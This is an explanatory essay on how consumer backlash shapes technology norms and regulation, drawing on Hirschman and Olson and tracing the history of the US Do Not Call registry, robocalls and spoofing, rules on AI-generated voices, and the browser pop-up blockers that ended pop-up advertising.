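# Consumer Backlash as a Force in Technology Norms and Regulation

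## What is consumer backlash, and how can it change a technology?

Consumer backlash is widespread objection to a product or practice, strong enough to press companies or lawmakers to act. The objectors may be people who use the product or people it reaches who aren't customers. For example, they may be a household that gets sales calls at dinner but buys nothing from the telemarketer, or someone whose visits to a news site are stored by an advertising firm they may never have heard of.

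Other kinds of opposition often occur alongside backlash. Workers protest over their own jobs and pay, and they can put pressure on a firm by striking, which consumers cannot do. Screenwriters who strike over AI-written scripts are in a labour dispute, while viewers who cancel subscriptions over those scripts are part of a backlash. Experts may criticise a technology for years before the public notices, and their criticism puts little pressure on a firm until many users take it up. Many bad products also fail without a backlash, because customers try them and then buy something else. A backlash includes a demand that a practice stop or change, whether or not the people making the demand keep using the product.

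### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two basic ways that unhappy consumers can respond. They can use exit, which means leaving a product or refusing to buy it, or voice, which means complaining, petitioning, protesting or lobbying to change a product or a rule. For example, car buyers who worry about dangerous vehicles can band together and press the manufacturer to build safer ones. Hirschman thought economists of his day had neglected voice, because they studied customers who switch suppliers and assumed that everyone else silently puts up with what they get.

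Exit is easy when there is a good alternative, but the firm learns only that the customer left. Customers who use voice can explain why they are unhappy, but this takes time and effort, and the firm can ignore them. Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves the complaining to people who care less.

Exit is barely possible for many technologies. A household cannot take its business away from a telemarketer, and giving up the telephone would be far worse than the nuisance of the calls. A member of a social network whose friends are all there faces lock-in, which is what a person loses by leaving a service that holds their contacts or data. Economists have run experiments to estimate that loss in money. People in these positions have only voice, which has a problem that another economist had described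 five years before Hirschman's book.

### Why a million losers stay quiet

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act together on a shared interest unless someone forces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. This holds even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it, because the benefit is a collective good, which reaches everyone in the group whether or not they helped to get it. Olson was challenging the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it together, much as one person acts on a private interest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

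As a hypothetical example, suppose that a million households each lose $12 a year to some practice, in wasted time and small charges, for a total of $12 million. The practice earns four firms $2 million each a year, or $8 million in total, so it costs households more than it earns the firms. A campaign certain to end the practice would cost $500,000.

No household will pay for the campaign alone, since it would spend $500,000 to save $12 a year. Split evenly among a million households, the campaign would cost each one 50 cents and save it 24 times that in the first year. But each household can reason that its 50 cents won't decide the outcome, and that it will get the $12 anyway if the others pay, so none of them pays. Finding the households, explaining the issue and processing the payments would also probably cost more than 50 cents per household.

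The firms don't have this problem, because any one of them could pay for a $500,000 counter-campaign and come out ahead within a year. Olson called such a group "privileged" because at least one member gains enough to bear the whole cost. The households are at a disadvantage because there are so many of them. Olson argued that as a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, a few members become unlikely to gain enough to cover the cost for everyone, and organising gets more expensive. The harm to the households is diffuse, meaning that it is small for each person but large in total, so few have reason to fight it alone.

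Now suppose each household can opt out of the practice by pressing a button, which takes thirty seconds, worth about 15 cents at $18 an hour. The household gives up 15 cents' worth of time and keeps $12, whatever its neighbours do. Nobody can free ride, because only households that press the button benefit. If 600,000 households press it, without any need to organize, the firms lose $4.8 million of their $8 million.

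Somebody still has to build the button and make firms respect it. Like the campaign, this work is a collective good, so it falls to someone with their own reason to do it, perhaps a browser company that wants more users or a legislator who wants votes.

Signing a petition also takes little effort, but the signer gains nothing personally, so on a strict reading of Olson's argument nobody should sign. Olson suggested in a footnote that below a certain threshold people do not weigh effort against benefit at all, and that voting and signing petitions often fall below it. He cited Samuel Johnson, who said that the English of his day would not give twenty shillings to restore the exiled Stuart kings, but would restore them by twenty to one if a vote were enough. If one household in ten signs, a legislator sees 100,000 names, but a signature that takes so little effort is weak evidence that the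 signer cares.

Much depends on how someone wires the button. The default is what happens if the user changes nothing. Under an opt-out, the practice goes on unless the person objects; under an opt-in, the law or the software forbids it unless the person agrees first. In the invented case, an opt-out that 600,000 households use leaves the firms $3.2 million from the 400,000 who never heard of the button, never got round to it or did not mind. Under an opt-in the firms keep only those households that they can persuade to say yes. If 50,000 agree, that is worth $400,000. The households have the same preferences throughout, and the firms' income differs eightfold. This is why an industry may accept a right to object quite calmly and then fight hard over the default. (The labels can confuse. The American Do Not Call registry is an opt-out from sales calls, though some authors call it an opt-in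 because people must enrol.)

### How the many sometimes win in a legislature

A law could end the practice for all million households at once, but here too a few firms have a great deal to lose and each voter has little to gain. The political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation on such differences, sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits are spread over many people or fall on a few. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the scheme as it stood in Wilson's work of the early 1970s. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a later book that Wilson edited, gives his names for the four combinations.

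| | Benefits spread over many | Benefits go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many** | Majoritarian politics, as with social security | Client politics, as with a subsidy for one product |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics, as with car-safety rules | Interest-group politics, as with labour against management |

A rule against the households' nuisance would be a case of entrepreneurial politics. Such rules are hard to pass because those who would lose have strong reason to fight, while those who would gain hardly notice. Wilson thought they could still pass, and his example was the American car safety legislation of the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organised business groups. According to Gustavsson, Wilson traced important new policies to dramatic events, extraordinary leadership, the rise of new political elites and the slow effect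 of ideas in the mass media. Once the public is watching, a politician has much to gain and little to lose by taking up the cause, and usually does so by pointing to an evil and, if possible, a particular corporation or industry that embodies it.

A sponsor who needs public outrage to pass a bill has little incentive to compromise with the industry, and the campaign shapes the remedy as much as any analysis of the problem does.

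The scheme leaves open what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, a question DeLong passes on from the legal scholar Peter Schuck. This gap matters for new technology because people may not know early on that they are among the losers.

Somebody also has to rouse voters who are paying no attention. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick's 1998 essay on American environmental law, draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold to explain how this can happen. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer instead of organising consumers, which Arnold considered nearly impossible. The press spread the labels, and challengers used them in elections. After Nader had done this several times, the threat alone was enough to worry some legislators. Environmental groups copied the method,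 and many have lasted for decades on small donations from members who get little personal benefit in return. Melnick concludes that Olson's model was seriously incomplete rather than wrong. That seems fair, because the model explains why most diffuse harms go unopposed but does not fully explain the exceptions.

Public anger may produce a law but fade before the law is enforced. Melnick recounts political scientist Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that most regulation comes out of short bursts of agitation, after which the public loses interest and the regulator settles into good relations with the industry. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument and wrote detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue into the environmental statutes, so that enforcement would not depend on people staying angry.

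More recent work focuses on scandal. In the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, the Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper describes "quiet politics", the areas where organised business dominates because the public pays little attention. He compares scandals to earthquakes that release pressure that has built up unseen. Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard develop the idea in their book *Billionaire Backlash*, but the host of the Niskanen Center's interview with them, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, says scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States. A review of the book in the magazine Prospect suggests that shared outrage may already belong to the past. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31 per cent of Democrats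 in one survey blamed insufficient regulation, compared with 14 per cent of Republicans. Among those who first heard the news from a source on their own side, the figures were 42 and 12 per cent. One scandal in a field that few people use is weak evidence that shared outrage is over, but it shows that two groups can be angry about the same event and want different things done.

### Four routes from anger to constraint

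People who object to an intrusive practice can block it themselves with self-help tools, meaning software or settings such as the pop-up blockers that web users adopted. These tools don't require the company's agreement or government action, but the industry can respond by looking for a form of the practice that they don't block.

A company may retreat by withdrawing or changing a feature after consumers object, as Microsoft did in 2013 when it dropped a plan to require its Xbox One console to check in online every day. A retreat can happen within days because only one company's management has to decide on it. But the same management can later reverse the decision, and rival companies aren't bound by it.

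A platform or an industry body may set a rule for everyone who depends on it, as Apple did in 2021 when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. Such a rule can bind thousands of firms without a vote in any legislature, and it tends to suit whoever makes it. Melnick uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for alliances between people acting on conviction and people acting on self-interest. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and bootleggers support it because it closes their competitors for a day. Melnick adds that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners and cannot sustain a policy for long once the Baptists lose their influence.

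The remaining route is law. The Do Not Call registry, for example, has let Americans refuse most sales calls since 2003. Laws can reach firms that are beyond the control of both customers and platforms. But this route also gives concentrated opposition the most chances to delay or weaken the result, and a law still needs someone to enforce it.

The routes often combine. A tool can spread until browser makers build it in and turn it on by default, and it then works as a platform rule.

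Whichever route people take, the result falls on a scale of four outcomes. The lowest is no change, where the practice continues despite complaints. The second is retreat, where one company backs down on one product. The third is a rule or norm adopted, where a legislature, platform or industry has accepted a limit that time has not yet tested. The highest is lasting constraint, where a rule or norm still limits the practice across companies years later. A statute that remains in force while the practice continues in another form does not count as a lasting constraint. The scale does not measure whether the public was right, so a lasting constraint on a harmless practice still counts as one.

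Remembered cases are a poor guide to how often consumer anger leads to a law. Historians write about the backlashes that did, which left behind a statute and an agency, while those that ended in nothing left some old complaints. Olson closed his book with the unorganised groups, including consumers, calling them "those who suffer in silence" and remarking that least was known about them. The same bias weakens confident readings of the past such as Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). This commentary argues that policymakers typically answer public alarm about a technology with new oversight, and that history has repeated this pattern many times, as with cars, television and the internet. Estimating how often the pattern holds would also require finding the technologies that annoyed or harmed people for years and drew no response, which is much harder.

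## How did anger at telemarketing produce the Do Not Call registry, and did it last?

Congress first legislated against unwanted sales calls in 1991, but Americans waited another twelve years for a list that stopped many of them. According to *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the Tenth Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld the registry, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 authorised a national database of people who objected to sales calls. The job fell to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks. It chose a lighter remedy, requiring each company from 1992 to keep its own list of people who had told it to stop calling. In 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, adopted the same approach under a 1994 law against telemarketing fraud and abuse.

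These company lists already let households opt out, but only one firm at a time, so each firm could call once before being told to stop. Many firms ignored the requests. A household could not check whether a firm had removed its number, and to prove a violation it needed its own record of who had called and what it had told them. Meanwhile, the number of telemarketing calls grew fivefold between 1991 and 2003.

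State legislatures acted before the federal government, and by the end of 2002, 26 states had passed some kind of do-not-call law, according to Kovacic and Hyman (2022) in *Regulating Big Tech*. The *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2003), House committee testimony by the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, puts the count at 27, with 25 states running registries. A firm that sold in every state had to pay about $10,139 a year for the state lists.

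Muris took over the FTC in 2001. He and Howard Beales, who ran its consumer protection bureau, spent the second half of that year planning what to do about privacy. They could draw on the state do-not-call lists and the agency's complaint database. Complaints about telemarketing had risen more than eightfold between 1997 and 1999 and kept climbing. In a speech that October, Muris described unwanted calls and spam as, in effect, a harm spread across many people.

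The registry began without a scandal, when an appointed official read a database of consumer complaints and saw an opportunity. Wilson's theory of regulation instead emphasizes dramatic events and politicians who want votes. Kovacic and Hyman describe the rule as a gamble for the whole FTC, since success would earn it political capital for less popular projects and failure would do it lasting damage. Both worked in the agency's General Counsel's office at the time, Kovacic as General Counsel, so they are well placed to know but also inclined to admire the rule.

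The FTC proposed a national registry in January 2002. It received more than 64,000 written comments, most of them hostile to sales calls and in favour of the list. The commissioners voted five to none to adopt the registry that December.

### How the registry works

People can register a telephone number for free, online or by phone. Telemarketers must get the list from the FTC and delete every registered number from their own calling lists. The FTC (2002) first required this every three months, but telemarketers must now do it at least every 31 days.

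Telemarketers pay for the registry through access fees. Under the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule Amended to Establish Fees for Industry Access* (2003), a firm got its first five area codes free and paid $25 a year for each additional one, up to $7,375 for the whole country. By fiscal 2021 the fee had risen to $66 per area code, and the maximum to $18,044. In fiscal 2025, 1,834 organisations paid a total of $17.7 million, and another 7,182 accessed five or fewer area codes for free, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

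A firm that calls a registered number can face a civil penalty for each violation. Kovacic and Hyman put the maximum at nearly $44,000, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $50,000.

Charities and political campaigns may call people on the registry. People conducting surveys may too, because they are not selling anything. A company may also call someone who bought from it in the previous 18 months or made an inquiry in the previous three months, unless that person has told the company to stop. Anyone on the registry can give a particular firm written permission to call.

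Orson Swindle, a commissioner who voted for the rule, thought these gaps were hard to defend because a call from a bank or a political fundraiser invades a home as much as any other. The FTC had no authority, or only partial authority, over banks, telephone companies, airlines and insurers. The FCC could cover many of them under the 1991 law, and it adopted a matching rule in July 2003, after FTC officials had spent months persuading its leaders that both agencies would gain.

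### Designing a rule to survive in court

The FTC usually pursued businesses for deceiving people or treating them unfairly, but most sales calls did neither. People complained even about polite, honest calls that came at dinner time. So the agency based its case on intrusion into the home. It relied on the 1994 law, in which Congress had told it to ban patterns of unsolicited calls that a reasonable consumer would consider "coercive or abusive" of their privacy. No court had tested whether that wording allowed a national list.

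The greater danger was a First Amendment challenge. Advertising has some constitutional protection, and agency staff thought a rule barring sales calls to everyone who had not asked for them would be much easier to attack than one that let households opt out. They took their model from *Rowan v. United States Post Office Department* (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a firm to stop sending mail they found sexually provocative. The justices reasoned that Congress had merely allowed a citizen "to erect a wall" that advertisers could not cross without consent. If each household decided for itself whether to block sales calls, the government could argue that it was enforcing private choices.

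Even so, the FTC's staff were unsure that *Rowan* still held, because in 1980 the Court had strengthened the protection of commercial speech. Requiring people to enrol also had a drawback, since calls would continue to everyone who did nothing, and the staff knew how strongly defaults affect behaviour. They went through the complaints again and judged that people were annoyed enough to enrol.

Federal Trade Commission staff expected millions of people to sign up in the first few days and concluded that they could not run the enrolment themselves. They hired AT&T, set strict performance requirements and tested the system with the company's engineers before the launch. They still underestimated demand, and so many people enrolled in the first hour on 27 June 2003 that the system nearly crashed.

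Americans registered more than 10 million numbers in four days. The list held over 28 million by 29 July and 41.7 million in late August, when the FTC (2003) reminded people that numbers entered by 31 August would be protected from 1 October. Some of these numbers came from states that transferred their own lists. On 30 September the total was 51,968,777. The enthusiasm impressed members of Congress, who soon asked for similar lists against spam and online tracking.

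As of 30 September 2025, the registry had 258,515,050 active registrations. This total counts telephone numbers, not people, and includes numbers that their owners have given up but phone companies have not yet reassigned. Registrations were originally due to lapse after five years, but Congress made them permanent in February 2008, a few months before the first ones would have expired.

### Two defeats and a rescue

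Telemarketers sued in federal courts in Oklahoma City and Denver, both in the Tenth Circuit, whose appeals judges had a record of scepticism about regulation. On 23 September 2003 the Oklahoma court ruled that Congress had never given the FTC the power to create a registry. Two days later the Denver court ruled that the registry violated the First Amendment because it blocked commercial callers but not charities. Enforcement was due to start within a week. In its *Defendant Federal Trade Commission's Emergency Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2003), the FTC asked the appeals judges to suspend the Denver order.

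The public was furious. *The Do-not-call List Controversy*, a law review article, compares the reaction to what might have followed if the judge had struck down both Social Security and the Super Bowl. Congress passed a law confirming the FTC's authority in three days, and President George W. Bush signed it on 29 September. By comparison, Kovacic and Hyman note, Congress took a week to authorise military force after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

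They also report that opponents came within four hours of blocking the bill. They say one of those opponents was Representative Billy Tauzin, who supported the registry in public and had opened a hearing in 2000 by remarking on the rise in complaints about telemarketing. This seems to conflict with their description of Congress's response as wholehearted, but both are probably right. Few members would risk voting against a registry with 50 million numbers on it, so an opponent's best hope was to delay the bill until time ran out.

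The new law dealt only with the Oklahoma ruling. Congress could not override the First Amendment by statute, so the registry's survival now depended on three judges. On 7 October they let the FTC enforce the registry while the case continued, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Tenth Circuit Allows FTC Enforcement of National Do Not Call Registry* (2003). Kovacic and Hyman attribute much of this to luck, since the court assigned judges at random and these three were much less hostile to the agency than their colleagues. They think the registry might never have started if the judges had refused.

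The same panel upheld the registry in full in February 2004. The judges applied the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, which requires that the government have a substantial interest and that the rule directly advance it without restricting much more speech than necessary.

On the second point, the judges used the telemarketers' own figures against them. The telemarketers had estimated that the average consumer received 2.64 sales calls a week. From this, the judges calculated that without the registry, telemarketers would make 6.85 billion calls a year to the 50 million registered numbers. The industry had also warned that it might have to lay off up to half its workers, which the judges took as evidence that the registry would work.

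On the third point, the fact that households enrolled themselves was decisive, as the FTC's staff had hoped. The telemarketers suggested that people could use caller ID and call-blocking devices instead. The judges said this would make consumers pay to avoid the calls and force them into a technological arms race with the industry. They accepted the exemption for charities and campaigns because the agencies had evidence that commercial calls caused most of the problem, and they declined to say whether a list that covered political calls would be lawful. Later that year the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

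### How far did calls fall?

Most people who registered said they got fewer telemarketing calls. In February 2004 the FTC (2004) publicised a Harris poll in which 57 per cent of American adults said they had signed up. Of those, 92 per cent reported fewer calls and 25 per cent said they had received none. Two years later 76 per cent of adults said they were registered, according to BetaNews' *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call* (2006). Of these, 61 per cent reported far fewer calls and 18 per cent none at all. Only 7 per cent said they were getting as many calls as before or more.

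How far unwanted calls fell is much less certain. Kovacic and Hyman say that they "dropped precipitously", but cite no data. The FTC promoted a survey by Customer Care Alliance that put the reduction at 80 per cent and found that people on the registry got 6 calls a month while people off it got 22. The GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out that the FTC could not measure the fall because nobody knew how many calls people had been getting before, and that the 80 per cent figure depended on people remembering how many calls they had received at least three months earlier.

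Arithmetic supports the auditors. Someone who gets 6 calls a month after an 80 per cent fall must have had 30 before, but the telemarketers' estimate of 2.64 a week comes to about 11 a month. People may have counted kinds of call that the industry left out, or remembered more calls than they received.

The comparison between 6 and 22 has a separate problem, which is that the registry may have increased calls to people who stayed off it. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, by the economists Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png, tested for this effect using the registry's timetable. According to a summary of the study by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), telemarketers had to stop calling the first wave, people who registered by 31 August 2003, from 1 October. Those who registered later had to wait about three months for protection. In markets where the first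 wave was 1 per cent larger, registrations after 1 October were 3.1 per cent higher, a link that would not be expected if enforcement for the first wave had no effect on anyone else. The link was stronger in larger markets and in those with more varied levels of education or more racial diversity.

Those percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. About 42 million numbers were on the list by the end of August 2003, and roughly 10 million joined between the end of September and the following June. One per cent of the first group is about 420,000 numbers, and 3.1 per cent of the second is about 310,000. That is still a large effect, about three later registrations for every four additional early ones.

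Their explanation is that the people most irritated by sales calls sign up for the registry first. Those who are left are on average more willing to buy, so calling them more often is profitable.

Suppose a firm calls each of a town's 1,000 households 10 times a month. A call costs 50 cents and a sale earns $100. Four hundred households never buy anything, and the other 600 buy once in every 100 calls on average. The firm spends $5,000 on 10,000 calls, makes 60 sales worth $6,000, and clears $1,000. Households are already less likely to buy on the sixth or seventh call of the month than on the first, so say an eleventh round would bring in only four sales. That round would cost $500 and earn $400, so the firm stops at ten.

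Now the 400 households that never buy join the registry. The firm makes 6,000 calls, still gets its 60 sales, and clears $3,000. An eleventh round now costs $300 and brings in $400, so the firm goes ahead, and perhaps continues until it is calling each remaining household 14 times a month, or 8,400 calls in all. Calls to the town have fallen by 16 per cent, but the households that did not register are getting 40 per cent more. Some of them lose patience and register too, and the firm's list improves again. A survey taken before they register would find that registered households got no calls and the rest got 14, but treating that gap as the effect of the registry would badly overstate how much the registry reduced calls.

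It is harder to say how much of this happened in real towns, because the economists measured registrations and inferred the extra calls from them. Places with many irritable people could also have many early and late registrations without any shift in calling. The researchers ran several tests to rule out such explanations and concluded that neither personal preferences nor neighbours copying one another accounted for the pattern, but in their published abstract they say only that the calls "possibly" shifted. Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, was more definite, concluding on his blog that a do-not-call list may help marketers rather than hurt them. The FTC had told the industry much the same in 2003, but firms that expected to lay off half their staff evidently disagreed.

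Such a shift hurts people who never got round to registering or never heard that they could. A rule that barred calls by default would have protected them too, but the FTC thought courts would strike it down.

### How callers got round the list

Some firms tried to exploit the exemptions. Companies may call their recent customers, so a few argued that anyone who filled in a sweepstakes entry form counted as one. The FTC rejected this and collected penalties from several of them. Other businesses, known as lead generators, collected telephone numbers through coupons, web advertisements or cold calls and sold them as the numbers of people who had agreed to sales calls. The latest version is what the FTC calls a consent farm, whose website offers a free prize or a job opportunity. Visitors who click through have supposedly agreed to calls from dozens or even hundreds of companies. The FTC considers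 such consent meaningless and has sued over the practice.

A change in telephone technology did far more damage. The registry works only if callers choose to obey it or the government can find and punish those who do not. In 2003 it was reasonable to expect that the government could find them, because placing millions of calls required a call centre with staff, equipment and an address. The FTC (2003) also made callers easier to trace by requiring telemarketers to send their number to the caller ID display, over objections from companies that called this impossible or far too expensive. One telemarketer, DialAmerica, told the agency that it had been doing so for more than two years at no extra charge. The agency noted in a footnote to the rule that the record contained no evidence of telemarketers using internet telephony.

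Within a few years, illegal telemarketers were using internet telephony heavily. It lets a caller place huge numbers of calls cheaply from any country. Easily available software also lets the caller spoof the number, so that the display shows a local or official number belonging to someone else. In a robocall, a computer plays a recorded message to whoever answers, so the caller needs salespeople only for those who respond. A robocall that tries to sell something is illegal without the recipient's written permission, whether or not the number is on the registry. But a caller who can't be identified has little reason to obey that rule and no reason to buy the list of registered numbers.

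Kovacic and Hyman admit that the FTC was slow to respond to new technology. The agency had warned in its own reports that such technology would complicate consumer protection, but its staff did not work out what that meant for the registry.

The agency's complaint figures show the rise. The 2009 and 2017 monthly rates in the table are the FTC's own, and the later ones are annual totals from the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) divided by twelve.

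| Period | Robocall complaints to the FTC per month |
|---|---|
| October to December 2009 | About 63,000 |
| Fiscal 2017 | More than 375,000 |
| Fiscal 2021 | About 286,000 |
| Fiscal 2022 | About 154,000 |
| Fiscal 2023 | About 96,000 |
| Fiscal 2024 | About 92,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 133,000 |

These figures count complaints, and the number of calls may have moved quite differently. The FTC does not verify the complaints and warns that they are not a survey. It records a complaint about a live caller only if the number called is on the registry, and its published figures leave out some subjects, such as political and charitable calls. The larger problem is that people's tendency to complain changes. People who have reported twenty calls without any visible result may not report the next one. Others let unknown numbers ring, or have a phone company that blocks suspicious calls, so they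 have nothing to report even if callers are dialling as often as ever. The FTC itself sometimes treats complaints as a count of calls. In its press release on the 2025 figures, it said that unwanted calls were about 48 per cent lower than in fiscal 2021, but that was the fall in complaints, from about 5 million to 2.6 million.

The registry has lasted as a constraint on identifiable businesses with something to lose. More than 20 years on, thousands of them still download the list every year, and no comparable limit on legal sales calls existed before it. But it does almost nothing to stop callers who break the law and hide, and by the mid-2010s those callers were responsible for much of what people were complaining about. It seems too harsh to call the registry a dismal failure, as some observers have, since without it people would presumably have received the legal calls on top of the illegal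 ones. Still, for many households that registered in 2003 to stop the phone ringing, the relief was temporary.

### Tracing, blocking and synthetic voices

Since 2003 the FTC has brought 173 lawsuits against 570 companies and 449 individuals, and has collected nearly $400 million. Recently it has also pursued the internet phone companies that carry illegal calls, which are easier to find than the callers. But in March 2024 a federal judge dismissed a case against one of these companies, ruling that it was protected by Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what others send through them.

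Congress tried to deal with spoofing in the TRACED Act of 2019. Under that law, the FCC required telephone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in most cases by June 2021. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. The receiving company checks the signature and can warn its customer or block the call if something is wrong. The signature is lost if the call passes through older equipment that does not run on internet technology. In 2025 the FCC proposed rules to close this gap, and it removed more than 1,300 telephone companies from a database in which they must be listed for other companies to accept their calls.

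Blocking has probably done more for the ordinary user. In 2012 the FTC offered a $50,000 prize for the best way to stop robocalls. It received 798 entries and chose three winners the following spring. One of them, Nomorobo, was on sale within six months, and its maker now reports that it has blocked nearly 4.1 billion calls. All the major telephone companies offer some kind of blocking or filtering. Since 2017 the FTC has released its complaints every day, including the numbers that callers displayed, and several blocking companies say this helps them spot abusive calls. Blocking is close to what the telemarketers recommended to the appeals judges in 2003. The judges objected that it would put phone users in an arms race, and that objection has held up rather well, though the telephone companies now do most of the blocking for their customers.

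Synthetic voices are the newest problem. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged voters there not to cast ballots. The next month, the FCC ruled that the 1991 law's limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. Companies therefore need a person's written consent before using an AI voice in a sales call, and anyone who gets such a call without having consented can sue. The FCC could act this quickly because it was interpreting an existing law, which Congress had written with much cruder machines in mind.

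The ruling has carried less weight in private lawsuits since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. Each judge can now decide whether an AI voice is "artificial", although it would be hard to conclude that it isn't. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed making callers disclose their use of AI, but the steps the FTC lists it as taking in 2025 concerned other matters, chiefly foreign callers, call blocking and signatures.

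The FTC ran a competition for ways to detect cloned voices and named four winners in April 2024. Cloned voices could also distort the agency's complaint statistics, which separate robocalls from live calls and from calls the person didn't classify. If a synthetic voice is good enough to pass for a salesperson, the complaint may well be counted as a live call.

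## Why did blockers end the pop-up window but not intrusive advertising?

Internet providers and browser makers drove the pop-up window off most of the web between 2002 and 2004, without any legislature banning it. They used self-help tools, the kind of remedy that the judges in the Do Not Call case had thought unfair to telephone users.

A pop-up ad opens a new browser window on top of the page someone is reading. A pop-under opens its window behind the page, so the reader may find it only after closing everything else and can't easily tell which site it came from. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credits the invention of the pop-up ad to Ethan Zuckerman, who worked for the web-hosting company Tripod at the time and has since apologised for it.

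### How a browser spots an unrequested window

A web page can carry scripts, small programs that the browser runs while it shows the page. A script can use the instruction `window.open` to open another window at a given address and size. Many sites used it harmlessly, for example to show a larger version of a photograph when a visitor clicked on it. Pop-up advertisers used it to open ads as soon as the page loaded.

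Because the browser runs the script that opens a pop-up, it can check what triggered the script. A browser with a blocker treats the new window as requested if the visitor clicked, but ignores the instruction to open it if the script ran because the page loaded or a timer ran out. Early blockers did little more than this, as Rapoza (2004) explained in *Avoiding the Latest Pop-Up Whacks*.

Pop-up blockers did not check what a window contained. Their test therefore needed little computing, and advertisers could not get around it by changing the ad, but it also blocked some windows that people wanted. In *Fine-Tune Your Web Site for Windows XP Service Pack 2*, Microsoft warned site owners that its blocker might interfere with pages that opened windows automatically. It let users exempt sites they trusted by adding them to a list.

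### Why advertisers kept buying a format that people hated

When the research firm GartnerG2 polled 2,667 internet users, 78.3 per cent called pop-ups "very annoying", according to Internet News' *IAR Bits and Bytes*. Advertisers bought them anyway because they worked. MediaPost's *Pop ups annoy but generate business* lists prices of $15 to $35 per thousand pop-ups and $3 to $7 per thousand ordinary banners. But in May 2003 the advertising network Advertising.com found that people clicked on pop-ups about 13 times as often. At the middle of each price range, pop-ups cost five times as much as banners but drew 13 times the clicks, so each click cost less than half as much.

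The online advertising market had collapsed around the time pop-ups spread, and publishers used them to fill space they could not otherwise sell. Internet News' *Are Pop-Ups Doomed?* (2002) reports that advertisers bought 11.3 billion pop-ups in the first seven months of 2002, and that 63 companies accounted for 80 per cent of them. This is the lopsided contest that Olson described, here between a few dozen firms and everyone with a browser.

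Complaints gave the firms little idea of how people felt. The travel site Orbitz, one of the heaviest users, said complaints came to less than 0.01 per cent of the pop-unders it served. It served 687 million pop-up ads in the first half of 2002, so that rate would allow for almost 69,000 complaints. Most annoyed people presumably just closed the window. Orbitz also limited itself to one ad per site every 24 hours, but the ad-delivery software could not easily apply a limit across different sites. Someone who visited 20 sites in a day could therefore get 20 Orbitz windows within that limit.

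### How blocking became the default

Individual companies were the first to pull back from pop-ups. In July 2002 iVillage, a network of websites for women, said it would stop selling them after 92.5 per cent of the visitors it surveyed called them the most frustrating feature of the web. (Some later reports changed this to the worst feature of iVillage's own site.) The company gave up little, since pop-ups made up only 5 to 6 per cent of its advertising space, according to ClickZ's *iVillage to Quit Pop-Ups*. It also went on selling pop-unders and kept a few pop-ups for its own promotions.

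Internet providers then began using pop-up blocking to attract customers. EarthLink began offering subscribers a free blocker that August. In October AOL stopped showing pop-ups from outside companies but kept its own, and EarthLink built an advertising campaign around this. Netscape added blocking to version 7.01 of its browser in December. Mozilla, the open-source browser on which Netscape was built, already had the feature, and Holovaty (2002) wrote in *Thursday's recommended links* that he had not seen a single pop-up since he began using it.

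Few people used these tools. After a year, 13 per cent of EarthLink's 5 million subscribers, about 650,000 people, had downloaded its blocker, according to ClickZ's *Pop-Ups Under Siege*. Netscape had 3.4 per cent of the browser market, and its blocker, like the one in Apple's Safari, was off by default. Weather.com and NYTimes.com said that blockers had made no visible difference to the number of ads they served. In July 2003 sites served 7.3 billion pop-ups, nearly three times as many as a year earlier.

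Microsoft's Internet Explorer, by far the most widely used browser, still had no blocker. In November 2003 Microsoft confirmed that it would add one in Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP, but did not say whether it would be on by default. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Jupiter Research, told Internet News (*An End to Pop-ups?*, 2003) that a blocker switched on by default would "effectively kill" pop-up advertising. He said nearly half of people online at home could already get a free blocker from their internet provider, but only a small percentage used it.

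The blocker was off by default in the test version Microsoft released that December. Elliott now expected advertisers to keep running pop-ups "for several more years", according to Internet News' *IE Pop-up Blocker Defaults to "Off"*. Microsoft said user feedback would decide the default, and a few months later it released a revised test version with the blocker on. ClickZ's *Default is "On" for Pending IE Pop-up Blocker* reports that many marketers thought this could end pop-ups. The update reached the public in August 2004.

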